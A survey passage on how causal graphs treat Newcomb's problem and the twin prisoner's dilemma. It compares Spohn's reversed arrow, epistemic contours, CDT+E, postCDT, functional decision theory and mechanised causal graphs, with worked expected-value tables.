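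In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), the philosopher Alan Hájek criticises the main arguments against giving probabilities to one's own options and suggests several uses for such probabilities. Liu and Price, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2018), consider the dispute largely a matter of terminology or of which model is in use. Their diagnosis fits Spohn's theory well, since his agents have these probabilities in one model and lack them in the other.

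However, the added arrow faces a problem when agents know their decision because, as Eells argued, their act then tells them nothing more about the prediction. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) illustrates his argument with a diagram in which someone has mistakenly drawn an arrow from the act to the state because the two have a common cause. Spohn deliberately draws such an arrow when the common cause is the decision. To give it any strength, he has to remove the agent's certainty about the decision, and everything that follows from that certainty, from the smaller model. Spohn can then use the arrow to compare the decisions the agent could make, rather than acts after a decision the agent already knows.

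### Whether the arrow may run against time

Spohn argues that he had to reverse the time order in step 2. If the new arrows followed time, step 4 would delete those from the decision's earlier effects, because they would lead into the act, but keep those from the act to the decision's later effects. The timing of these effects makes no difference to their causal relation to the decision, so it shouldn't determine which arrows remain.

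This argument has some force. Suppose the predictor scans the agent's brain just after the decision, and an assistant fills the box based only on the scan, either before or after the agent picks one box or both. The general rule, followed by an intervention on the act, would lead CDT to recommend two-boxing if the box is filled before the pick and one-boxing if it is filled after. That would be absurd, because the same scan determines the contents in both cases.

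The argument shows that the two versions need the same treatment, but not that both need an arrow from the act to the contents. A two-boxer can leave the arrow out of both, since the act doesn't affect the contents in either. Spohn objects that this loses the information about the common cause, but two-boxers deny that this information should affect the choice. His argument depends on a premise in the 2003 paper, where he says that the expected utility of a decision can differ from that of the corresponding act, and that only maximising the utility of the decision is then rational. Reversing the arrow builds this premise into a graph that no longer contains the decision.

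Anyone who accepts the premise but dislikes backward arrows can leave the decision node in the graph and intervene on it, which also favours one-boxing. So the case for one-boxing doesn't depend on the reversal, although the arrow from the act to the prediction does. Sjölander also avoids backward arrows, saying it is logically impossible for the act to affect an earlier prediction. In Sjölander's graph, the arrow to the prediction comes from the agent's decision theory, and factors such as age and education may influence that theory.

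Another option is a notation that doesn't require choosing a direction for the arrow. Spohn mentions that Thomas Richardson and Peter Spirtes have a more general theory of deleting variables, which doesn't assume an order in time. Their graphs can use a two-headed arrow between variables that share a hidden cause. This describes the relation between act and prediction more accurately than an arrow in either direction. But one head points at the act, so an intervention on the act removes the arrow, and CDT recommends two-boxing again.

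### What the arrow measures

Two more calculations, which are not Spohn's, help show what the added arrow means. The first uses the same numbers as before to compare intervening on the act with intervening on the decision.

| Intervention | Probability that one-boxing was predicted, if set to one box | The same, if set to both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| On the decision, in the reflexive graph | 0.99 | 0.01 |
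| On the act, in the reflexive graph | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| On the act, after truncated reduction | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the reflexive graph, intervening on the act doesn't change the decision, so it doesn't change the prediction either. After truncated reduction, intervening on what looks like the same act node gives the figures for intervening on the decision. The arrow therefore shows how the prediction would differ if the agent had decided differently. It misrepresents what would happen if something changed only the act, just as the arrow from needle to storm misrepresents what would happen if someone pushed the needle.

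In principle, an experiment could show the difference between the effects of acts and decisions. Randomly assigning the players' acts, as in the experiment that MacDermott and colleagues describe, would show no effect on the prediction. But if experimenters could randomly assign the players' decisions before the predictor examined anyone, perhaps by persuasion, they would find an effect with a strength of 0.98.

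The second calculation allows for agents who don't always do what they have decided to do. Suppose the act matches the decision 95% of the time, whichever decision the agent makes, and the predictor still reads the decision with 99% accuracy. Taking one box is now imperfect evidence of having decided on one box, so its value as evidence depends on how common that decision was in the first place. Let π be the prior probability of deciding on one box, and let w be the probability that an agent who takes one box had decided to do so. Then:

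w = 0.95π / (0.95π + 0.05(1 − π))

P(one-box predicted | one box) = 0.99w + 0.01(1 − w)

The same method gives the probabilities for agents who take both boxes:

| Prior probability of deciding on one box | One-boxing predicted, given one box | One-boxing predicted, given both boxes | Strength of the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.882 |
| 10% | 0.675 | 0.016 | 0.659 |

With the lower prior, many of the people who take one box had decided on two and slipped, and the predictor usually left their box empty. One-boxing is still far better in both rows. But an intervention on the decision gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 whatever the prior is, so the arrow no longer exactly matches the effect of changing the decision. Deciding on one box is worth $990,050, including the occasional extra $1,000 from taking both by mistake, and deciding on both is worth $10,950.

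The prior can reverse CDT's recommendation. If the prior is below about 1 in 18,500, or equally close to 1, the arrow's strength falls below 0.001 and CDT recommends two-boxing. The self-knowledge condition sets the prior at exactly 0 or 1, which would reduce the strength to zero. Spohn removes this certainty from the smaller model but doesn't replace it with another prior, so the model no longer contains enough information to determine the arrow's probabilities.

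A related problem arises if agents are certain of their decision and always carry it out. The other acts then have a probability of zero, so probabilities conditional on them are undefined. In a footnote to his 2003 paper, Spohn suggests starting with small positive probabilities and letting them shrink towards zero. This works when the act always matches the decision, because the arrow's probabilities are then 0.99 and 0.01 for every prior strictly between 0 and 1. It fails if the chance of a slip stays at 5% while the agent's doubt about the decision disappears, because the arrow's strength then disappears too.

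In his later talk, Spohn sets aside failed attempts and weakness of will to keep the basic case simple. The reduction theorem doesn't support the obvious repair, which is to give each act the probabilities of the matching decision, 0.99 and 0.01. Those figures come from intervening on the decision, not from deleting a node and keeping the correlations among the rest, and intervening on the decision requires no arrow from the act to the prediction.

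## Edges that stand for knowledge or logical connection instead of causation

Spohn had to choose a direction for his arrow, but neither direction works well in the twin prisoner's dilemma. An arrow from your act to your twin's makes CDT recommend that you cooperate. For CDT to recommend the same to your twin, the arrow must run the other way, and a graph with both arrows has a loop. Several authors have therefore kept the causal arrows unchanged and connected the matching nodes with undirected links.

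### Epistemic contours

Much of what people know about how variables are related isn't causal. For example, a temperature in Celsius fixes the temperature in Fahrenheit without causing it. Ordinary causal graphs can't represent such relations because they assume that each variable can be set separately. In *Concrete Causation*, Poellinger (2012) adds an undirected edge called an "epistemic contour", which represents a one-to-one function between the values of two variables, so anyone who knows one value can work out the other. His examples include unit conversions, pairs of names such as "lightning" and "atmospheric electrostatic discharge", and a general who is alive if and only if his heart is beating.

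An intervention deletes the arrows into a variable as usual, but it doesn't delete contours. The variable at the other end of the contour takes the matching value and loses its incoming arrows too. Variables joined by contours therefore behave like a single variable with several names. Poellinger also requires that merging them into one node leaves a graph without loops.

His graph of Newcomb's problem has five nodes. Arrows run from the decision to the act, from the prediction to the filling of the boxes, and from both the act and the filling to the money. A contour joins the act to the prediction. An intervention that sets the act to one-boxing removes the arrow from the decision but leaves the contour, which sets the prediction to "one box". The box is then filled with $1,000,000, which the agent gets. Setting the act to two-boxing gives the agent $1,000 by the same steps.

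In *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* (2013), Poellinger developed this analysis as a reply to Spohn. He thinks Spohn's common cause adds a predisposition that isn't in Nozick's story, and that it reduces deciding to discovering what one was already inclined to do. The contour links the prediction to the final act, however often the agent has changed their mind, so Neal's objection to Spohn, that people can reconsider in front of the boxes, doesn't apply to Poellinger's analysis.

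In the prisoner's dilemma, the same edge represents each prisoner's belief that the other thinks the same way. In Poellinger's version, each prisoner serves one month if both stay silent and three months if both confess. Setting one prisoner's act to silence also sets the other's to silence, so silence is better. The same reasoning favours cooperating in the twin dilemma.

A one-to-one function can't represent a predictor who is right only 99% of the time. One repair is to let the prediction always match the act and have an assistant fill the box wrongly in one game in 100. One-boxing is still worth $990,000, but the errors now come from the assistant instead of the predictor.

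The contour doesn't completely avoid backward causation either. Poellinger says that the act only "determines" the prediction and doesn't cause it, but he accepts that the act causes the filling of the boxes, which normally happens before the act. He concedes that this would not work as physics. He defends it as an account of how people organise what they know, since he takes causation itself to be a relation between representations of events. A two-boxer who asks what is physically in the box has little reason to be persuaded.

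### When a variable gets its value from two places

As Poellinger acknowledges, contours conflict with the causal Markov condition because they make two variables match perfectly without a causal link or a common cause.

A contour can also conflict with the causal arrows, for example by requiring two readings to be equal when separate causes set one to 0 and the other to 1. For observations, Poellinger handles this by giving the variables default values. If only one reading has an unusual cause, he keeps that reading, sets the other equal to it, and removes the arrows into the other. If both have unusual causes and the readings disagree, the graph is useless for that case.

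To model an intervention, he removes the arrows into both variables. Suppose we add to his graph the scan of the agent's brain that the predictor uses to make the prediction, with an arrow from the scan to the prediction. Setting the act deletes that arrow, so the calculation assumes that the prediction would follow the act even if the scan indicated something else.

*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) makes this step explicit. In one example, the temperature is 35°C, and a patient will get heatstroke at 40°C or above. If the modeller sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104 while an equation still holds the Celsius variable at 35, the model has no solution. The modeller must also "disconnect" the Celsius variable from its equation. The Celsius variable then changes to 40 to satisfy the constraint relating the two scales, and the patient gets heatstroke.

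Their method shows that a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem has to assume that the prediction is disconnected from the scan. If the scan has identified a two-boxer and the prediction must match both the scan and the act, the model has no solution when the act is set to one-boxing. Disconnecting the prediction from the scan favours one-boxing, while dropping the requirement that the prediction match the act favours two-boxing.

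Disconnecting is easy to justify for the thermometer, because both numbers describe a single temperature, but the act and the prediction are separate events. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) distinguishes constraints that hold by definition from those that result from a replaceable mechanism. The hours a person spends on different activities in a day add up to 24 by definition. A predictor's accuracy seems to depend on a mechanism, unless the story stipulates that the predictor can't be wrong.

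### Linking nodes that compute the same thing

Two copies of a program are more like the two temperature scales, since it is a matter of logic that they give the same output for the same input. A 2014 forum proposal called causal decision theory with entanglement, or CDT+E, builds on this fact. It treats an agent as a function that takes the agent's beliefs and a decision problem and returns an act. Agents a₁ and a₂ are "entangled" over decision problems d₁ and d₂ if:

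a₁(b, d₁) = a₂(b, d₂) for every set of beliefs b

This relation groups together the nodes of a causal graph that compute the same thing. The agent chooses one output for its whole group and works out the consequences as CDT normally would.

In the twin dilemma, a CDT+E agent tries to prove that its own node and its twin's are entangled. It compares the structure of the two programs without running either, so they don't end up simulating each other forever. If the source code is identical, the proof is immediate. The agent then cooperates, because mutual cooperation is worth 3 and mutual defection is worth 1. If it can't find a proof, it defects. The definition of entanglement compares agents with the same beliefs, so two copies with different information might still act differently.

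Programs that always act alike can also be written differently. One might check whether a number is even, and the other whether it is odd, before they reach the same answer. No general method can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they agree on all inputs, so two players who would always match may both defect because neither can prove that they match. A stricter version of the definition, which requires the agents to agree on every possible decision problem, rules out cooperation between players who differ only in whether they like chocolate.

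CDT+E takes one box if the causal graph shows the predictor running the agent's decision procedure. A predictor who judges people by their faces or past choices doesn't run that procedure, so there is no logical connection to prove, and by its own rules CDT+E should take both boxes. The theory also has no method for finding the relevant computations in the world and adding them to the graph. The proposal was an attempt to make rigorous the theory based on correlated computations that Yudkowsky presented in *Timeless Decision Theory*.

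### Fixing the value of a common effect

The blog post *postCDT* links the twins using only ordinary arrows. Each act has an arrow to a third node, which is 1 if the acts match and 0 if they don't, and the post fixes this node at 1. As in Stern's burglar case, fixing a common effect makes its causes correlated, so the agent's act becomes evidence about its twin's. To evaluate an act, the agent deletes the arrows into it and then conditions on both the act and the fixed value. If the node is perfectly reliable, the agent cooperates.

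The post allows the node to be only approximately reliable, in which case the starting probabilities matter. Suppose it reads 1 in 99% of cases where the acts match and in 1% of cases where they don't. Let y be the probability that your twin cooperates before we take the fixed value into account. If you cooperate, the probability that your twin does too is:

0.99y / (0.99y + 0.01(1 − y))

When y is 0.5, this is 0.99, so cooperating is worth 2.97 and defecting is worth 1.04. But if y is below about 0.005 or above about 0.99, defecting is better. An agent who starts out nearly certain of what their twin will do can therefore defect, even though the fixed node makes matching acts likely.

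The post admits that it is odd for a graph to contain an effect that always turns out the same way. One commenter suggests that the node represents a logical fact, which we can think of as caused by all its concrete instances. Fixing its value then amounts to saying that logic is consistent. This makes sense for two copies of a program, because the program can't return two different answers to the same question.

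However, the post doesn't explain which nodes should have fixed values, and a bad choice leads to bad advice. For example, if we fixed the node for the fallen door in Stern's burglar case, *postCDT*'s rule would recommend kicking the door down, which Stern considers a mistake.

### The rule for crossing an edge

The two-headed arrow that marks a hidden common cause is symmetrical, like a contour, but intervening on either variable deletes it under the standard rule given in *Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* (2024).

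Statisticians also use undirected edges, with more than one rule for how an intervention changes them. In *Alternative Markov and Causal Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (2015), intervening on a variable deletes any undirected edge that touches it. In *On a hypergraph probabilistic graphical model* (2018), intervening turns any undirected edge that touches the variable into an arrow pointing away from it.

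A three-node graph of Newcomb's problem shows how much this matters. The act and the prediction each have an arrow to the money, and another link joins the act and the prediction. Suppose that half of all agents take one box and that the prediction always matches the act. For the CDT+E row, suppose also that the predictor runs the agent's program.

| Link between act and prediction | What happens to the link when the act is set | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
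|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed arrow | Deleted | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Undirected edge, 2015 rule | Deleted | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Undirected edge, 2018 rule | Becomes an arrow from act to prediction | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Epistemic contour | Stays and sets the prediction | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT+E group | Stays, because both nodes are set together | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Matching node fixed at 1 | Stays, with its value unchanged | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

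All six versions fit the same record of past games. They differ only in whether a change in the act carries over to the prediction, and this alone determines the advice. Drawing an edge therefore doesn't support one-boxing until someone justifies the rule that lets a change carry across it. Under the same rule, if we put a contour between a barometer's needle and the storm, pushing the needle would appear to change the weather.

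The justification for the 2018 rule is causal. The rule replaces a feedback process, in which two variables keep influencing each other, with one-way influence from the variable that has been set. *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (2026) also associates undirected edges with processes that have settled into equilibrium, and notes that this interpretation is needed only to make sense of interventions. The twins can't communicate, and the predictor has finished before the agent acts, so neither puzzle involves feedback.

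### Smoking and the return of EDT

When the edge carries all the correlation between act and prediction, CDT gives the same values as EDT, as it did with the added arrow. Poellinger suspects Spohn of staying within evidential reasoning, but the same charge applies to Poellinger's own graph. A two-boxer can say that Poellinger has exempted from intervention the one correlation that EDT would have used.

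The charge is fair for Newcomb's problem, but these theories differ from EDT because they still delete ordinary arrows into the act, and so ignore correlations that come from an ordinary common cause. Whether this difference is principled depends on what prevents someone from drawing the special edge between smoking and cancer when a gene or lesion causes both.

Poellinger answers that in medical cases, research would probably reveal the true common cause, and a free choice would cut that cause's influence on the act. In the prisoners' case, he thinks, there is nothing more to discover. But he also suggests that the prisoners might think alike because both are committed to the same gang code, which looks like a common cause. Research might also reveal how Newcomb's predictor works. If a contour is appropriate only while nobody has identified the common cause, the right choice could change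 as soon as someone identifies it, even if the predictor's accuracy stays the same.

CDT+E has a firmer criterion, which is that something must compute the smoker's decision to be entangled with the smoker. A lesion doesn't compute it, so the arrow from the lesion to smoking remains an ordinary arrow that an intervention deletes.

*postCDT* tentatively suggests that its rule may act like CDT when you are the only copy of yourself and like EDT when there are others. A lone smoker would then smoke. A commenter observes that the advice then depends on how many copies you consider, and an example shows why this is a problem. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and 90% of those with it smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. For a lone smoker, the probability of having the lesion is 0.5 whether they smoke or not. Now add an exact copy of the smoker on another planet, who has the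 lesion if and only if the smoker does, and fix a node that represents their choices matching. Setting the smoker's act deletes the arrow from the lesion to that act but leaves the arrow from the lesion to the copy's act. If the smoker smokes, so does the copy, and the probability of the lesion rises to 0.9. If the smoker abstains, it falls to 0.1.

The rule can now advise against smoking, although the copy has no effect on the smoker's health. According to the post, this happens because the rule deletes the arrows into your own act but not those into your copy's act. The post's author worries that the proposal is just "a weird unmotivated modification of EDT". Poellinger's rule and CDT+E avoid the problem by deleting the arrows into every linked node, so the probability of the lesion stays at 0.5 and the smoker can smoke.

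## Arrows from the agent's decision rule or algorithm

Two copies of a program act alike because they run the same program, but a graph that only links their acts leaves the program out. Another approach adds a node for the program, or for whatever else produces the act, and draws arrows from this node to the act and to the prediction. The agent then compares its options by changing the new node instead of the act, so the graph needs no arrow from the act to an earlier event. Which option this approach recommends depends on what the new node represents.

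### Three places to intervene

In the blog post *Decision theory*, Salamon (2009) described three nodes on which an agent could intervene when comparing its options. One is the act, as in ordinary CDT, and an agent that intervenes there takes both boxes.

The arrows can also start from the agent's "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its acts. This circuitry produces the act, and a predictor who scans the agent's brain reads it, so it has arrows to both the act and the prediction. One-boxing circuitry causes the predictor to fill the box, so an agent that intervenes on its innards takes one box. Every arrow in this graph is an ordinary causal arrow running forward in time. The graph resembles Spohn's, but it doesn't require the agent to have decided before the scan, because the predictor reads the machinery that will make the decision. A two-boxer can still reply that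 the scan is over by the time the agent deliberates.

The remaining node is the output of the agent's algorithm, treated as a mathematical fact. It has arrows to the agent's act, to the forecast of any accurate predictor and to the acts of other agents running the same algorithm. An agent that intervenes on this output also takes one box. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that intervenes on its innards cooperates only if they physically influence the other player, for example because that player has scanned them. An agent that intervenes on its algorithm's output also cooperates with a player in a sealed room, if that player is likely enough to be running the same algorithm.

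A mathematical fact has no date, so it can't be too late to affect it, but it is hard to see how anyone could affect it at all. One commenter on Salamon's post compares the node to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once invoked to explain fire. Another points out that nobody explains why two plants are alike by saying that both are instances of a Platonic plant. This commenter would rather compare the processes in the two heads directly.

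In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give the main argument for the algorithm node. If the acts of two identical, deterministic agents have separate, unlinked nodes, CDT compares cases that can't occur, in which one agent cooperates and the other defects. With a single algorithm node above both acts, the agent compares only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent who does the same as you 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Their graph adds a random variable that determines whether the opponent copies you. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone, cooperating has an expected value of 2.4 and defecting 1.8.

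Soares and Fallenstein credit this idea to both Yudkowsky and Spohn, who arrived at it independently. The two versions are only partly alike, because Spohn treats the decision as a physical event at a particular time, which makes it closer to Salamon's innards.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, built a full theory around the algorithm node, and Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, later presented it in *The Journal of Philosophy*. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) regards its decision process as a mathematical function, which takes the agent's beliefs and observations and returns an act. It chooses the output that would have the best consequences. In Newcomb's problem the formula is:

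FDT: EU(a) = ∑ₛ P(s | do(function returns a)) × U(a, s)

This is CDT's formula with a different variable inside the "do". Because the function has arrows to both the act and the prediction, setting its output changes both. At 99% accuracy, the expected values are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the arrows with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. If they work properly, both show 7336, although neither affects the other. Each display "subjunctively depends" on the sum. Subjunctive dependence can involve causal dependence, as when a scribe copies down what a calculator shows. Two calculators that both happen to be pink aren't related in this way, since buying a green one would not have changed the colour of the other. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator,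 and an imperfect predictor is like a calculator that sometimes goes wrong.

The comparison also gives Yudkowsky and Soares a reply to the dominance argument. For them, changing the act while holding the prediction fixed is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 while the sum is still 7336. A two-boxer can accept the comparison and say that an intervention is supposed to break this link. Someone who tampers with one calculator's display learns what that display causes, while the other calculator still shows 7336.

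Spohn's arrow weakened as the agent became certain of the decision. FDT avoids this problem because it intervenes on the agent's decision function instead of conditioning on the act. An FDT agent may be almost sure that it will take one box, and so about 99% sure that the million is there, but it still calculates that the box would probably be empty if its function returned "both".

In the case where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, the function has an arrow to smoking but none to the cancer, so FDT recommends smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares defend treating this case differently from Newcomb's problem with an argument that a causalist can accept. A follower of CDT would gladly make a binding commitment to take one box before the prediction is made, but would refuse to make one to give up smoking, because that wouldn't prevent the cancer. So even by CDT's standards, the predictor responds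 to something about how the agent chooses, and the lesion does not.

FDT and EDT differ more clearly in a blackmail case, because the self-knowledge that Eells relied on doesn't help there. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. A perfect predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and sends a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two situations: there are no termites and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and the homeowner won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying.

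The homeowner's function has an arrow to the letter but none to the termites, so the probability of termites, t, is the same whatever the function returns. If it returns "pay", the letter comes whenever there are no termites, and the expected loss is t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the expected loss is t × $1,000,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing, as CDT does.

### Mechanised causal graphs

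MacDermott and colleagues obtain a node similar to the function node from a general method, the mechanised causal graph, which Hammond, Fox, Everitt and colleagues had already used to study games in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). In such a graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of an act is the decision rule variable, and its value is the agent's policy. The mechanism of a barometer's needle might be how accurately the needle follows the pressure.

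Arrows can also join one mechanism to another. In games, these arrows point to the decision rule variables, because players choose their rules based on how the game works and what rules the others follow. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) calls a graph with no arrows between mechanisms "independent". In an independent graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's rule could not influence the prediction, so adding an arrow for that influence is a further assumption about the predictor.

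MacDermott and colleagues make this assumption. In their graph, the agent's decision rule has one arrow to the act and another to the predictor's mechanism, which has an arrow to the prediction. The act and the prediction each have an arrow to the money, as before. The rule is now the common cause, in place of the predisposition.

Three theories then correspond to three calculations on one graph:

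EDT: E[money | act, observations]

CDT: E[money | do(act), observations]

FDT: E[money | do(rule)]

EDT and CDT give the same advice on this graph as on the graph with the predisposition, for the same reasons. FDT intervenes on the rule, which leaves the arrows from the rule to the act and the prediction in place. The intervention therefore affects the money through both, and FDT recommends taking one box.

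FDT's calculation differs from CDT's in two further ways. It leaves out the agent's observations, and MacDermott and colleagues intend it for a graph whose arrows may represent logical causation, the supposed dependence of every instance of an algorithm on the algorithm's output. Separating these differences gives six theories. An "updateless" theory evaluates whole rules without considering the agent's observations, while an "updateful" theory evaluates acts given those observations.

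MacDermott and colleagues apply the six theories to Newcomb's problem, a version with two transparent boxes, and the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the transparent version, the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing the million there. The table shows what each theory recommends to an agent who sees the million.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
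|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

(A sentence in their text has CDT taking one box when the boxes are transparent. This is a slip, and their table correctly gives two-boxing.)

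Updateful FDT, which MacDermott and colleagues believe is new, comes closest to adding an arrow from the act to the prediction. They suggest reversing the arrow between the rule and the act, arguing that choosing an act logically affects which rule the agent has. The act then influences the rule, which influences the prediction.

### Why cooperating with a twin needs logical causation

Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects against a twin. The predictor in Newcomb's problem examines the agent, so the agent's rule physically influences the prediction. An experimenter could measure this influence by randomly assigning rules to people before the predictor examines them. An agent who evaluates rules by their physical effects therefore has reason to adopt a one-boxing rule, without any special notion of causation.

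The twins' policies have no such connection. The same source code compiles separately into your policy and your twin's. Intervening on your policy doesn't change your twin's, so defecting is better for the same reason as when CDT intervenes on the act.

Under logical causation, changing your policy means changing what the source code compiles into wherever anyone compiles it. MacDermott and colleagues draw this as an arrow from your policy to your twin's, though they say the two policies might instead influence each other. You and your twin then act alike, so cooperating is better than defecting.

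The same distinction can matter in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor never examines the agent but runs a separate copy of its program. The copy is then like the agent's twin, and changing only the agent's own policy would not affect the prediction. Updateless CDT would therefore take both boxes, and one-boxing would need logical causation too.

Physical causation can produce cooperation between twins if the agent acts early enough. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that follows CDT, is about to be copied, and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, CDT recommends becoming a cooperator, because the change will carry over to the copy. After the copying, CDT recommends against the same change, because each copy treats the other's choice as independent of its own.

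Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent that follows CDT and could rewrite itself would adopt a mixed theory. It would then take into account its influence on anyone who examined it after the change, but not on anyone who already had its original code. They regard this as a serious fault, since someone with the old code could still exploit the agent. A causalist can answer that the agent would be taking into account exactly the predictions that its rewriting could affect.

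### Transparent boxes and loops

When the boxes are transparent, the agent sees what the predictor did and then chooses, so the graph needs an arrow from the prediction to the act. Adding an arrow from the act to the prediction would then create a loop, which causal graphs don't allow.

The loop reflects a real problem with the story. Suppose the predictor forecasts what the agent will do, and the agent takes one box if and only if the million is absent. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing and fills the box, the agent takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, the agent takes one. Either forecast is wrong, so the story can't include both this agent and an accurate predictor. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the problem isn't specific to causation, since even the statistical claim that the box is full in 99% of cases where this agent takes one box would be false.

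They avoid the problem by making the prediction depend on the agent's rule. The predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to seeing a full box. Arrows then run from the rule to both the prediction and the act, and from the prediction to the act, without forming a loop. The table compares the two kinds of forecast for a perfect predictor and each of the four possible rules.

| Agent's rule | Forecast of the actual act | Forecast of the response to a full box |
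|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | Million present | Million present |
| Always take both boxes | Million absent | Million absent |
| One box if the million is present, both if absent | Correct either way | Million present |
| Both boxes if the million is present, one if absent | Wrong either way | Million absent |

The forecast of the response to a full box determines the contents in every row, but the forecast of the act leaves them undetermined in the last two. The predictor is right about the contrary agent in the last row, who sees an empty box, takes it and gets nothing.

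FDT recommends taking one box even when the agent can see the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who takes one box when it sees the million and both when it doesn't can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. An agent who always takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of both CDT and EDT would pay to bind themselves to the better rule in advance, and that an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act.

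Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to one by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for a promise to pay $1,000 on reaching the city, but only if she judges the promise to be sincere. Many people think the hitchhiker should pay, even though the rescue is over by then. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the two problems equivalent and attribute people's differing intuitions to how the stories are told.

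In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek reports the more common intuition about the boxes, that leaving a visible $1,000 behind wastes money. In another thought experiment, Bomb, ignoring what you observe does much more harm. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes it while defending a version of FDT. You can go right, which costs $100 and is safe, or left, which is free. The predictor puts a deadly bomb on the left if it predicts that you will go right, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You read a note saying that it predicted you would go right and that the bomb is there. FDT still recommends going left, even though this will kill you. The policy of going left almost always saves $100, and it meets a bomb so rarely that it is worthwhile unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶.

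*Pragmatic FDT* replies that this is a rare case where a good policy loses, much as a company that refuses to pay ransoms will occasionally suffer for it. Someone who isn't persuaded can still keep the arrow from the algorithm. Updateful FDT recommends one-boxing when the box is opaque and cooperating with a twin, but it takes account of what the agent sees, so it also recommends taking both boxes when they are transparent and going right in Bomb. Bomb is therefore an objection to updatelessness and doesn't settle whether the agent's algorithm influences the prediction.

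### Choosing a theory for a whole population

Sjölander draws an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction and uses it to compare theories instead of acts. A predictor might pick up signs of the theory in the agent's eye movements or neural activity. The act itself doesn't affect the prediction in this model, so CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

Sjölander complains that writers often say one theory does better than another without defining "better". Sjölander proposes judging theories from the viewpoint of a policymaker who could get everyone to follow the same theory, perhaps through education, and wants the highest average payoff.

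Let x be the small prize and z the large one. If everyone followed theory d, the average payoff would be:

average(d) = x × P(takes both boxes | do(theory = d)) + z × P(one-boxing predicted | do(theory = d))

Followers of CDT always take both boxes. Followers of EDT take one, provided the correlation between act and prediction is strong enough. Write c for the probability that the predictor foresees one-boxing when everyone follows CDT, and e for the same probability when everyone follows EDT. Then:

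average(CDT) = x + z × c

average(EDT) = z × e

average(CDT) − average(EDT) = x − z × (e − c)

So the CDT population does better only if e − c, the theory's effect on the prediction, is less than x/z. With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001, the same as the threshold for single acts. If the predictor identifies people's theories with 99% accuracy, the effect is 0.98, and the EDT population averages $990,000 while the CDT population averages $11,000. If the predictor looks only at background factors such as age and education, getting everyone to follow EDT changes none of its forecasts and costs each person $1,000.

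Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT if the beliefs each theory relies on are correct and the theory affects the payoff only through the act. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition when the predictor responds to the theory itself.

Sjölander shows that a theory that sometimes picks at random can beat both of these theories, depending on how the forecasts respond to the probability of each act. For example, if a predictor forecasts whichever act is more likely, people who take both boxes 49% of the time will always find the million and average $1,000,490.

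A two-boxer can accept all of this, just as causalists accept that it's valuable to acquire a one-boxing disposition before the prediction. A person standing in front of the boxes isn't choosing what everyone learned at school. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) simulates competition between followers of FDT and followers of other theories, and the same reply applies to it. Both measures rank theories by how well their followers do. Whether such a ranking also shows which act is rational is already disputed in the old debate about why two-boxers aren't rich.

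### Discovering logical causation

The physical arrows in these graphs raise no new problem of evidence, because an experimenter could in principle test them by assigning acts, rules or even theories at random. Logical causation cannot be tested this way, since nobody can change the answer to 6288 + 1048 and observe the effect on calculators. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem", because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find out what the theory requires it to know. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that working out how to discover logical dependencies may be FDT's largest open problem.

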